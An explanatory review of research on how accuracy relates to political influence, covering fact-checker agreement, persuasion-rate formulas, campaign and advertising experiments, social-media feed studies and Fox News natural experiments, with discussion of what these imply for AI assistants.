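# Does Accuracy Determine Influence? Media-Effects Evidence Applied to AI Assistants

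## What do accuracy and influence mean, and how are they measured?

People get most of their political information secondhand, from newspapers, broadcasters, campaigns, acquaintances and now also AI assistants, the general-purpose chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok). A source's accuracy is the share of its checkable claims that are true. Its influence is the change it causes in what people believe, feel, think important or do, compared with what would have happened without it. Accuracy and influence need not go together. A website can be wrong every week and still have millions of readers who act on what they read there, while a statistical office publishes correct figures for decades that hardly anyone opens or believes. A third quantity, how accurate the audience thinks the source is, may partly explain this.

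### Scoring accuracy

The definition of accuracy leaves open who decides what is true. For news, it is usually a professional fact-checker, who researches a claim or article and gives a verdict. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, gave three fact-checkers the same 207 articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. All three reached the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on the rest. Their numerical ratings correlated at 0.62 overall (1 would be perfect agreement) and 0.56 for political articles. Fetzer (2023), in *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news claims, researchers say*, describes a study in which four fact-checking platforms, including Snopes and PolitiFact, generally agreed. The material may explain some of the difference, since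 fact-checking organisations choose their own claims, while Facebook's algorithms picked out doubtful articles.

Allen and colleagues also asked 1,128 Americans to rate the articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The average rating from a politically balanced group of about a dozen of them agreed with the fact-checkers' average about as closely as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

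Checking article by article is slow, so many researchers score whole outlets instead. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, applies nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. A site with fewer than 60 points out of 100 counts as unreliable, as *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* explains. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, which together cover 11,520 web domains. The correlations between sets ran from 0.32 to 0.86, so the experts broadly agree on how outlets rank. But the share of outlets that fall below a given cut-off varies widely between sets. With a cut-off of 0.60 on a common scale from 0 to 1, 80% of the domains in one set fail, compared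 with 29% in another, partly because the sets cover different outlets. An outlet score is also only a rough measure of accuracy as defined above, because it rewards good practice as well as true claims and treats everything on a site alike, even though low-rated sites often reprint accurate Associated Press stories.

Who should judge accuracy is politically contentious. Allen and colleagues cite a finding that 70% of Republicans, and half of Americans overall, think fact-checkers are biased. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted the fact-checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021 and found that Republicans did not receive more than Democrats, though a count cannot show whether the verdicts were fair. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*,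 replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, which flags a post on the platform X when users of differing views agree that it misleads. They found 2.3 times as many flagged posts by Republicans as by Democrats. The dispute has also reached the courts. In October 2026, NewsGuard asked appeal judges to stop the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, from enforcing a condition of a merger between two advertising groups, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026).

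For AI answers, researchers usually split each answer into single claims, check every claim and report the share that is true. The result depends heavily on which claims they count. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media and collected 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers. The evidence supported 929 claims, refuted 250 and could not settle 559; the other 175 were opinions or otherwise neither true nor false. Accuracy is therefore 79% among the claims that the evidence supported or refuted, and 49% among all claims. Neither figure describes everyday use, since the questions came from rumours. Nearly half of the questions have answers that can change over time, so researchers also need to record the date of each verdict. Only a quarter of the claims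 answered the question directly. Asked whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, one model wrote that it normally costs money, which is false, and added the number to dial. Counting those two claims equally understates how badly the answer failed.

The splitting can introduce errors. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a program may alter a claim while isolating it, so that the score applies to something the model never wrote. This seems to be rare with good tools. Two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) and found one that misstated the original answer. Large studies also use a model to check the claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used one to score 466,769 claims from 0 to 100 and counted anything above 50 as accurate.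 These scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The three fact-checkers in the Facebook study agreed less closely with one another, though they were rating different material.

### What an accuracy score misses

Suppose a city raises its minimum wage, after which a few restaurants close and cleaners earn more. If a newspaper reports that unemployment has doubled when it hasn't changed, the report is false, and a fact-checker can give the newspaper a lower accuracy score. If the newspaper reports the closures but leaves out the cleaners' higher pay, every sentence is true but the reader gets a lopsided picture. This is selective coverage. The newspaper could also report both facts but consistently present the law as a burden on small businesses, or as overdue fairness to the low-paid. This is framing, the choice of which aspects to stress and in what words. Neither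 selective coverage nor framing changes an accuracy score. Lin and colleagues similarly note that content from the *New York Times*, which scores 0.86 on their combined scale, can lean left while being factually accurate.

### Kinds of influence, and how to detect them

Influence also takes several forms. A reader who learns the new minimum wage from a newspaper has gained knowledge. If she comes to support the law, her attitude has changed. A month of front-page stories about wages may have neither effect but still convince her that wages matter more than schools, which researchers call agenda-setting, or lead her to judge the mayor by his record on wages, which they call priming. Framing, the way the coverage presents the law, may change her view of it without giving her any new facts. If the coverage gets her to vote when she would otherwise have stayed at home, it has mobilised her.

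All of these are changes relative to what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe, and simple comparisons of audiences are a poor substitute. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, discuss a survey in nine mainly Muslim countries. CNN viewers were 30% more likely than people who watched neither CNN nor Al Jazeera to believe that Arabs carried out the September 11 attacks, and Al Jazeera viewers were 40% less likely. The channels may have persuaded their viewers, or the viewers may have chosen the channel that suited what they already thought.

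A randomised experiment removes that choice by assigning people to receive the message or not at random. The groups are therefore alike on average beforehand, and any difference afterwards comes from the message or from luck, which statistics can bound. In one experiment from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), 5,198 people either talked with a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, watched a human advocate argue for the same policy, or watched an unrelated video. The researchers recorded their opinions immediately afterwards and again five weeks later. Such designs establish cause, but they mostly measure what people say in a survey after the researcher has ensured that they received the message.

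A natural experiment measures real behaviour but gives the researcher less control. It relies on an event that exposed some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their politics. For example, local cable companies in the United States added Fox News in different years. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared votes in otherwise similar towns with and without the channel, and estimated a Republican gain of 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The method's weakness is that the researcher has to argue that exposure was unrelated to people's politics.

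Some evaluations of AI persuasion ask people how persuasive a message seems, but Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely track how much the message changes people's views. Many AI experiments record agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the effect in percentage points. An effect of 8 points means that average agreement ended 8 points higher than in the control group. This can happen because everyone shifted a little or because a few people shifted a lot, and it may not change how anyone would vote.

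### The persuasion rate

Raw effects are hard to compare across studies, because a message that reaches one person in ten cannot shift the totals as far as one that reaches everybody. Economists therefore use the persuasion rate, the share of people whom a message converts among those it reached who did not already agree. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, write it as

f = 100 × [(yT − yC)/(eT − eC)] × 1/(1 − y0)

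T is the treatment group, such as towns that received a new channel, and C is the control group. yT and yC are the shares of each group that take the action being measured, such as voting for the party the channel favours. eT and eC are the shares exposed to the message, and y0 is the share that would have acted without it. The formula assumes that the message persuades a fixed fraction f/100 of the exposed people who would not have acted without it. The share of each group that acts is then y0 plus the group's exposure times (f/100) × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's share from the treatment group's and solving for f gives the expression above.

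Suppose exposure is 20 percentage points higher in the towns with the channel, the party's vote share is 0.5 points higher, and half of the voters would have backed the party anyway. Then f = 100 × (0.005/0.20) × 1/0.5 = 5%. Of every 1,000 voters, the channel reached an extra 200. Of those, 100 would not otherwise have backed the party, and the channel persuaded 5 of them.

A message can therefore be highly persuasive even when the totals barely change. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's illustration, reminders to vote raise turnout by one percentage point, but only 10% of the treatment group received one and 80% would have voted anyway, so the persuasion rate is 50%. A tiny shift in an election result does not by itself support the "limited effects" view that media and campaigns mostly reinforce existing opinions and seldom change them.

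The measure also has weaknesses. Nobody observes y0 directly, so researchers usually substitute yC, which is safe only if few people in the control group saw the message or the effect is small. For vote shares, they have to adjust the formula because a message can change whether people vote as well as how they vote. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual calculation often overstates the true causal rate.

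### Why perceived accuracy should matter

Why would one expect accuracy to govern influence at all? The clearest argument comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Take a question with a yes-or-no answer. A listener gives "yes" a probability p, then hears a source answer "yes", and believes that the source is right with probability a whichever answer is true. Her new probability should be

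pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

If a listener starts at 50% and thinks the source is right 60% of the time, she should move to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20), or 60%. A listener who thinks the same source is right 90% of the time should move to 90%. If the source is actually right 60% of the time, the second listener has reasoned correctly but is still 30 points too confident, because her calculation uses her belief about the source's accuracy rather than its real accuracy. An excellent source changes nobody's opinion if its audience believes it is right only half the time (a = 0.5). Prior opinion also matters. Someone already at 95% moves only to about 97% after hearing a source she thinks is right 60% of the time.

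The same reasoning applies to bias. In DellaVigna and Kaplan's model, viewers who know exactly how far a channel leans fully correct for its bias, and on average they become no more favourable to its side. A new channel can persuade viewers until they learn how far it leans. Viewers who know about the bias but correct for it too little stay persuaded.

Real audiences sometimes discount a source's bias and sometimes don't. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report research by Brian Knight and Chun-Fang Chiang in which newspaper endorsements of candidates moved voters only when they came as a surprise, as the Bayesian account predicts. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also report a study of stock analysts whose firms had business with the companies they rated. Large investors ignored these analysts' inflated advice to buy, while small investors followed it. Only experiments can show whether people discount what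 an unreliable AI assistant tells them.

### Receiving and accepting

Bayes' rule applies once somebody has heard the message, and most people never hear most political messages. In *Information, Values, and Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller (1991) therefore treats opinion change as two steps. A person must first receive a message, which means encountering and understanding it, and then accept or reject it. Zaller made these steps the core of an influential theory, and the teaching summary *John Zaller's RAS Model* sets out its axioms. People who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People resist messages that conflict with their leanings, but only to the extent that they know enough to notice the conflict.

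Under the two axioms, people who follow politics more closely receive more messages but accept a smaller share of them. As a hypothetical example, if close followers receive 90% of messages and accept a tenth of those, 9% of messages change their minds. People who pay moderate attention might receive half and accept 30% of those, which gives 15%, while people who pay almost no attention might receive a tenth and accept half of those, which gives 5%. In this example, the middle group is the most easily influenced. A source's reputation for accuracy mainly affects whether people accept its messages, and it doesn't help if they never open the source.

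Two decades after his main book, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, judged this core sound but thought he had overrated the importance of the opinions it explains, which people take from party leaders and repeat in surveys. He cites work by Gabriel Lenz showing that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but then give them little weight when they vote, so a change in someone's stated opinion may not change their vote.

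### Assistants and models told to persuade

Chen and colleagues apply Zaller's two steps to chatbots and note that nearly all earlier research had tested only acceptance, among people who were already in the conversation. In most of these experiments, the models were also instructed to persuade, which limits what the results can tell us about ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned their models one of eight strategies, the plainest of which was "Be as persuasive as you can", and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models instructed to persuade with expert human persuaders. A persuasion-prompted model is one that has been given such instructions, whether by an experimenter or a campaign. Research on these models often measures information density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, and sometimes measures the truth advantage,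 which is the extra success of arguing for a true position over a false one.

People who use an AI assistant start the conversation themselves and usually want an answer, and the assistant has no instructions to persuade them. Because they asked, they are very likely to take in what it says. It can influence their politics only through its errors, omissions and framing, and the size of that influence depends on how often people ask it political questions. The effect measured in an experiment with a model prompted to persuade does not provide any of these quantities.

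## How much do news and campaigns change political opinion?

Researchers have disagreed since the 1940s about whether media and campaigns mostly reinforce existing opinions, which is known as the limited-effects view. Critics of this view say researchers have measured the wrong outcomes, covered too short a time, or studied too few people. Hardly any of the experiments in this debate vary the accuracy of the message. They measure how much ordinary political messages change people's opinions, which gives a baseline for judging how much an inaccurate source could change them.

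### The 1940 election and Klapper's synthesis

Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied the 1940 contest between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie in Erie County, Ohio. They interviewed a panel of about 600 people every month from May to November, asking how they meant to vote and what they had read and heard. Because the same people answered each time, the researchers could see who changed their minds and when. They reported in *The People's Choice* that the campaign reinforced the original choice of roughly half the panel and converted about 8% from one side to the other. Religion, social standing and whether people lived in town or country predicted most of their votes before the campaign had properly begun.

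Lazarsfeld and his colleagues explained this partly by selective exposure. Republicans and Democrats mostly read and heard their own party's material, so the arguments seldom reached the people they might have converted. The heaviest users of campaign news were also the most firmly decided. The researchers also pointed to social ties. Families and friends tended to vote alike, so a voter who did meet an opposing argument would talk it over with people who rejected it. Voters who wavered often credited a conversation rather than a newspaper or a broadcast. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues suggested that ideas pass from the media to a minority of attentive "opinion leaders", who pass them on to everyone else.

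Joseph Klapper reviewed two decades of such research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). He concluded that the media ordinarily work through these other influences, and so reinforce opinions more often than they change them. New issues were an important exception. The media can be quite effective at creating opinions on a new issue, because people have no opinion to defend and their friends have no settled view to enforce.

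The Erie County study had no control group, so it could not show what the campaign had changed. If a newspaper kept a Republican from defecting, the panel would show only that he had not changed his mind. The study also mainly tracked vote choice, so it would have missed agenda-setting, which became the classic reply to the limited-effects view in the 1970s.

### A new era of minimal effects?

In 2008 W. Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar argued that the media's effects on opinion were becoming limited again, for new reasons. When three television networks dominated American news, millions of people with little interest in politics watched the evening broadcast because little else was on. Cable and the internet let those people leave for entertainment and let partisans choose outlets that agreed with them. The uninterested viewers no longer received political messages, while the partisans already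 accepted the ones they received. They added that so much choice makes self-selection a bigger problem for surveys.

R. Lance Holbert, R. Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason replied in 2010 that Bennett and Iyengar had defined influence too narrowly, and that strengthening an attitude is also a form of persuasion. They distinguished preferring agreeable news from avoiding disagreeable news, which is the weaker tendency. They also argued that people who seek out information have more reason to think about it, which could make it more persuasive. This argument would apply equally to people who ask an AI assistant questions.

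Both sides were largely arguing from theory. Over the following years, researchers ran enough randomised experiments to put numbers on the dispute.

### Campaign contact

The largest collection of experiments covers direct contact by American campaigns through letters, phone calls, visits and advertisements. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine they ran with an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. The campaigns were real and chose their own targets and messages. The paper reports effects in percentage points of support for the candidate or ballot measure, among people the campaign reached.

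| Setting | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Averaged across existing experiments, the best estimate is that campaigns near a general election win over about one in 800 of the voters they contact. If half of those voters already supported the candidate, the persuasion rate among the rest is about 0.3%. Much of the estimate's precision comes from one large mail experiment. The evidence on personal visits was so thin that Kalla and Broockman ran their own studies, and nearly all of these also showed no effect on whom people supported on election day.

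Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most voters in a general election already know whom they prefer from the party label, and by the autumn they have heard the arguments they care about. Voters can't rely on party labels in this way in primaries and ballot measures. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in both as clear, but the interval for primaries includes zero, so the evidence for ballot measures is much firmer.

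Older critics of limited effects explained findings like these differently. They said each side's advertising might work, but the other side's reply cancels it. Kalla and Broockman answer that their experiments randomise individuals, and an opponent who does not know who is in the treatment group cannot reply to that group alone. The experiments show that one more contact achieves very little while both sides are campaigning. They do not show what would happen if one side stopped campaigning and left the other unanswered for months.

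Some campaigns did change votes by telling carefully chosen people about an opponent's unusually unpopular position. A canvassing organisation also ran experiments early in the 2016 race to find which voters responded, then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017). Finding such voters takes money and skill, and the method worked only in some elections.

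### Political advertisements

Advertisements reach far more people than canvassers do. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans over 29 weeks. In most weeks, they randomly assigned people to watch one of two current advertisements, both, or a car insurance commercial, and then asked about the candidates. On average, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate it targeted by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

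Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects on particular people, which consultants who sell targeted advertising tend to promise. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and results were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in contested and safe states. They also showed how journals could make the effects look more varied than they were by publishing only statistically significant results. For candidate ratings, readers would then have seen one large success and three advertisements that backfired, and could have invented theories to explain the difference.

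Each experiment measured the effect of one more advertisement in a year when campaigns aired hundreds of thousands. To estimate the effect of a whole campaign, researchers have compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, which received different amounts of advertising. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti (2018) found that when one presidential candidate's advertising lead grew by a standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between places), that candidate's lead in votes grew by about half a percentage point. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw later compared elections from 2000 to 2018 and found much larger effects in contests for lower offices than in presidential ones. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* reports that these three concede that much about televised advertising is still unknown, partly because no candidate will stop advertising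 for the sake of an experiment.

Researchers came closer to that test in 2020, when Meta let them replace every political advertisement in some Facebook and Instagram users' feeds with a non-political one for the six weeks before the election. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Hunt Allcott and colleagues report no significant effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of Donald Trump. Without the change, the average Facebook participant would have seen political advertisements 132 times, but mostly from the party they already supported. Fundraising advertisements made up 46% of the appearances of presidential advertisements, and persuasive ones only 26%.

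The brief's null result rules out a large effect on the election, but online advertisements could still have been several times as cost-effective as television. The researchers calculate that $1,000 of advertising on the two platforms gained at most 30 net votes, and they cite an estimate of 6 votes per $1,000 for television.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

The same collaboration with Meta also tested the effect of changing people's feeds. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 users and, for some of them, lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The share of posts from these sources fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group, and stayed low for three months. Users with changed feeds also saw less from sources that repeatedly posted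 misinformation. None of eight measures of opinion changed detectably, including belief in false claims and dislike of the other party.

Another experiment replaced the usual feed with posts in chronological order. People spent much less time on the platforms, but a larger share of what they saw was political or came from untrustworthy sources, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University. Again, political attitudes did not measurably change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports the same outcome when researchers removed reshared posts. These experiments changed how much unreliable material people saw without measurably changing their opinions, but each also changed several other things about the feed.

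*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to deactivate for one week. The longer deactivation reduced political participation, mostly online. People who left Facebook for longer seemed to know less general news, and may also have believed less of the misinformation circulating at the time. Effects on polarisation, turnout and trust in the election were close to zero.

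A later experiment on X produced a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Before the study, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

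Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalties and feelings about the opposing party did not change. Turning the algorithm off changed none of these opinions, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants.

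Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and led some users to follow conservative activists. Users who later left the algorithmic feed still followed those activists and kept seeing their posts. This may explain some of the null results from Facebook, where researchers took something away from people who had used the platform for years. Such an experiment can miss earlier influence that does not wear off within weeks.

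The studies also differ in platform, year and question. The X study covered current events, while the Facebook studies focused mainly on polarisation and party attitudes. The results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. On X, opinions on policy and current news shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but not slightly smaller ones.

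Gauthier and colleagues also describe an independent experiment on X in which researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down the feed. This changed how users felt about the opposing party. The two experiments are good evidence that feeds have some political effect, though neither shows that feeds change votes.

### Chosen news and unfamiliar issues

Many of the larger effects come from experiments in which researchers choose what people watch. During the 2016 campaign, Ethan Porter, Kimberly Gross and Thomas Wood assigned people to watch a presidential debate, in some cases followed by half an hour of commentary on Fox News or MSNBC. Porter explains in the Niskanen Center's *How Presidential Debates Influence Voters* (2019) that viewers of the Fox commentary rated Trump's performance more highly and viewers of the MSNBC commentary rated Hillary Clinton's more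 highly, but voting intentions did not change.

Many people who watch a programme in an experiment would otherwise have watched something else. Kim and Carlson (2026) found in *Assessing Fox News Exposure Across Platforms* that about a quarter of Americans reported any use of Fox News in April 2022, and that even its leading programmes averaged fewer than three million viewers. If a programme moves people by 4 points when they are assigned to watch it, but only a tenth of the public would choose to watch, average opinion shifts by 0.4 points. This assumes that regular viewers respond like everyone else, but they may respond less because many already agree. Kim and Carlson note that effects sometimes disappear once researchers account for people's news preferences.

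Forced-exposure experiments are still useful for estimating how a message would affect people who don't normally see it. Natural experiments, such as those on the spread of Fox News to new towns, also reflect people's choices about what to watch, which is one reason their results can differ.

The size of the effect also depends on the topic. Klapper's exception for new issues fits the modern results fairly well. Campaigns seem to have more effect in ballot measures than in general elections, and television advertising has more effect for candidates for lower offices, whom voters barely know, than for presidential candidates. On X, opinions about a recent war and a new set of criminal cases changed, but party loyalty did not. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may need more than a few weeks to shift. An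 average effect from presidential elections is therefore a poor guide to how much a source can change opinion on an obscure tax proposal, and vice versa.

### How long effects last

Campaign effects usually fade quickly. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded Rick Perry's re-election campaign for governor of Texas to randomise where and when its early television advertisements ran. Kalla and Broockman's compilation lists an immediate effect of 5.4 percentage points and a later effect of about zero. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital advertisements by precinct and found a small effect on the Democratic vote share. They described an emerging consensus that effects in general elections are small and decay rapidly.

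News can have longer effects. Porter reports that some of the debate experiment's effects on moderate partisans remained a week later. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025), Baum, Berinsky and colleagues ran three experiments on marijuana and on breaking up large technology companies to measure directly how long persuasion lasts. They chose these issues because both parties were divided on them, which left room for persuasion.

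In the first study, some participants read a Fox News article against legalising marijuana, others an MSNBC article in favour, and others an article about grocery shopping. The Fox article moved opinion by 0.13 standard deviations immediately, which was just short of statistical significance, and by 0.21 about two weeks later. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point. Many participants had chosen another article to read in the second week, so the later figure does not isolate the effect of one article.

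The other two experiments avoided that complication by giving people material only once. In the third, participants who watched an MSNBC clip wanted to break up 0.49 more companies, from a list of nine, than those who watched a cooking video. A week later the difference was 0.23, which was still statistically significant. A Fox clip reduced the number by 0.31 at first and by 0.11 after a week, and the later effect was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, which used articles, the MSNBC effect lasted and the Fox effect disappeared. Across these two experiments the researchers made eight comparisons after a week. Two were statistically significant, and both were effects of MSNBC material on the number of companies people wanted to break up. Some effects of a single clip or article can last a week, but nobody can yet predict which ones will.

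Regular viewers watch hundreds of clips, so it matters whether the effects add up. Baum and colleagues compared one article with two, but their estimates were too imprecise to answer this. For two Fox articles, the plausible range ran from about five times the effect of a single article in the opposite direction to more than five times in the intended one. They calculate that, under favourable assumptions, an experiment would need at least 12,000 participants to settle the question for Fox alone, and about 36,000 with their original design, and it would still only compare one article with two.

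### Effects too small to see

Election results can turn on much smaller effects than most experiments can detect. In 2016 Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, by less than one percentage point each. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a half-point change in a candidate's vote share from a starting point of 50%. With two equal groups, the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of success, the number of people needed in each group is

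n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.005² ≈ 157,000

The first bracket holds the standard values for that threshold and that chance of success, 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of an evenly split vote, and 0.005 is the half-point effect. The experiment would need about 314,000 people in total. Asking people beforehand how they intend to vote can reduce that number. If their answers and other background facts explain three quarters of the variation in votes, about 78,000 people are enough. That is still more than twice as many as Coppock and colleagues recruited over eight months.

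Allcott and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their Facebook deactivation study, which had nearly 20,000 participants. They found that leaving Facebook may have reduced the number of people who said they voted for Trump, but the result missed the threshold they had set in advance, so they could neither establish the effect nor rule it out.

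## Have outlets with poor accuracy records changed votes or behaviour?

Some outlets that have spread well-known falsehoods have also changed how people vote, and two television hosts' coverage of COVID-19 probably affected how soon their viewers took precautions. The evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a cable company's channel list, the reach of a television signal, a newspaper owner or a boycott largely determined who received a message. Hardly any of the researchers scored the outlets' accuracy. They usually measured or assumed political slant, and evidence of the outlets' errors comes from separate, mostly anecdotal sources.

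### Fox News reaches American towns

Fox News, a conservative cable channel, launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 about a fifth of American towns had it on cable. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2006) argue that towns got the channel largely by chance. Using data from 9,256 towns in the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, they estimate that it raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, which implies that it persuaded 3 to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. They also found effects on turnout and Senate votes.

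Their data on availability had a serious flaw. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) reports that nearly 40% of the places counted as having no Fox on cable did have it, and a quarter had received it since 1998. With better data, the estimated gain is still positive but falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points, less than the figure people usually quote.

Within a few years, researchers also could no longer compare towns with and without Fox, because almost every cable subscriber could get it by 2002. To study later elections, they needed something else that changed how much people watched.

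### What a channel number can reveal

Martin and Yurukoglu used Fox's place in the local channel list. A cable company might put Fox at number 25 in one area and 65 in another. Popular, long-established channels usually have low numbers, so viewers looking for something to watch tend to start there and often stop before the high ones. A low number therefore brings Fox extra viewers who weren't looking for it.

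Channel numbers were fairly arbitrary. In the mid-1990s, cable companies were upgrading their equipment and adding many channels at once, and a new channel often got the next free slot. Companies then avoided moving channels so as not to confuse customers.

Martin and Yurukoglu compared areas of the same state with similar populations and found that lowering Fox's channel number by one standard deviation added about 2.5 minutes of viewing per person per week. The same change raised the Republican vote share in 2008 by about 0.3 percentage points. Dividing the second result by the first gives 0.12 points for each extra weekly minute, or roughly 7 points for an extra weekly hour. The hourly figure is an extrapolation, since channel numbers rarely change anyone's viewing by that much. The estimate also applies only to people whose viewing depends on a channel number, who may be less attached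 to a party than Fox's regular audience.

These results assume that cable companies did not give Fox better channel positions in places that were already turning Republican. Fox did not have lower channel numbers in areas whose demographics predicted more Republican votes or more Fox viewers. Its position was also unrelated to votes and campaign donations in 1996, before the channel could have had much effect. The most convincing check uses satellite subscribers, who live in the same neighbourhoods but see a national channel list. Fox's number on the local cable system did not predict how much Fox they watched. When the researchers compared only places within the same county, the estimated effect on votes was about as large, but they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

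### Fox News and MSNBC under the same test

Martin and Yurukoglu also applied the method to MSNBC and found no clear effect on votes. The estimate leaned towards the Democrats, as expected, but was imprecise. MSNBC had a much smaller audience than Fox, and before 2006 its language was no more liberal than CNN's. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a left-leaning channel can persuade voters.

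To estimate the effect of a whole channel, they built a model in which people prefer channels close to their own views and then drift towards the views of the channels they watch. The table gives the model's results, including persuasion rates among viewers who initially held opposing views.

| Election | Persuasion rate, Fox News | Persuasion rate, MSNBC | Republican vote share due to Fox News on cable |
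|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 58% | 16% | 0.46 points |
| 2004 | 27% | 0% | 3.59 points |
| 2008 | 28% | 8% | 6.34 points |

Fox's total effect grows in the model because its audience roughly doubled and its slant became more conservative. The 6.34-point figure has attracted a lot of attention, but it depends on much stronger assumptions than the 0.3-point figure. The model assumes that viewers never react against a channel, and that left and right slant attract people in the same way. The persuasion rates are also very different from DellaVigna and Kaplan's 3 to 8%, partly because the two teams measured viewing differently.

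*The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2021) later extended the comparison to 2020. It found little effect of channel position on the presidential vote in 2000 or 2004, which makes the model's 3.59 points for 2004 look doubtful. A one-standard-deviation improvement in position raised the Republican share by 0.37 points in 2008 (not statistically significant), about 0.5 in 2012 and about 0.6 in 2016 and 2020. Effects on recent Senate and governor elections were similar. Ash and colleagues also analysed surveys of about 661,000 Americans and found signs that Fox increased the share who call themselves Republicans. Because Fox rarely covers local candidates, they conclude that it changed people's general political loyalties.

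The published version, *From viewers to voters* (2024), estimates a gain of 0.5 points or more from a small increase in viewing. Dolan (2025), in *Fox News exposure linked to Republican gains in elections over two decades*, gives that increase as 22 minutes a month. The gain is therefore about 0.1 points for each extra minute of viewing per week, close to Martin and Yurukoglu's figure. Effects of this size can matter in a race as close as Wisconsin's in 2020, which Joe Biden won by 0.6 points.

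Fox has also influenced people who were already Republicans. Li and Martin (2025), in *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements*, studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement that challenged the Republican leadership from 2009. A better channel position for Fox did not noticeably increase attendance at the movement's first big rallies. In the 2010 campaign, it raised Tea Party candidates' share of the primary vote and increased donations to them, but not to other Republicans. Television, like campaign contact, may persuade voters more when party labels can't guide them.

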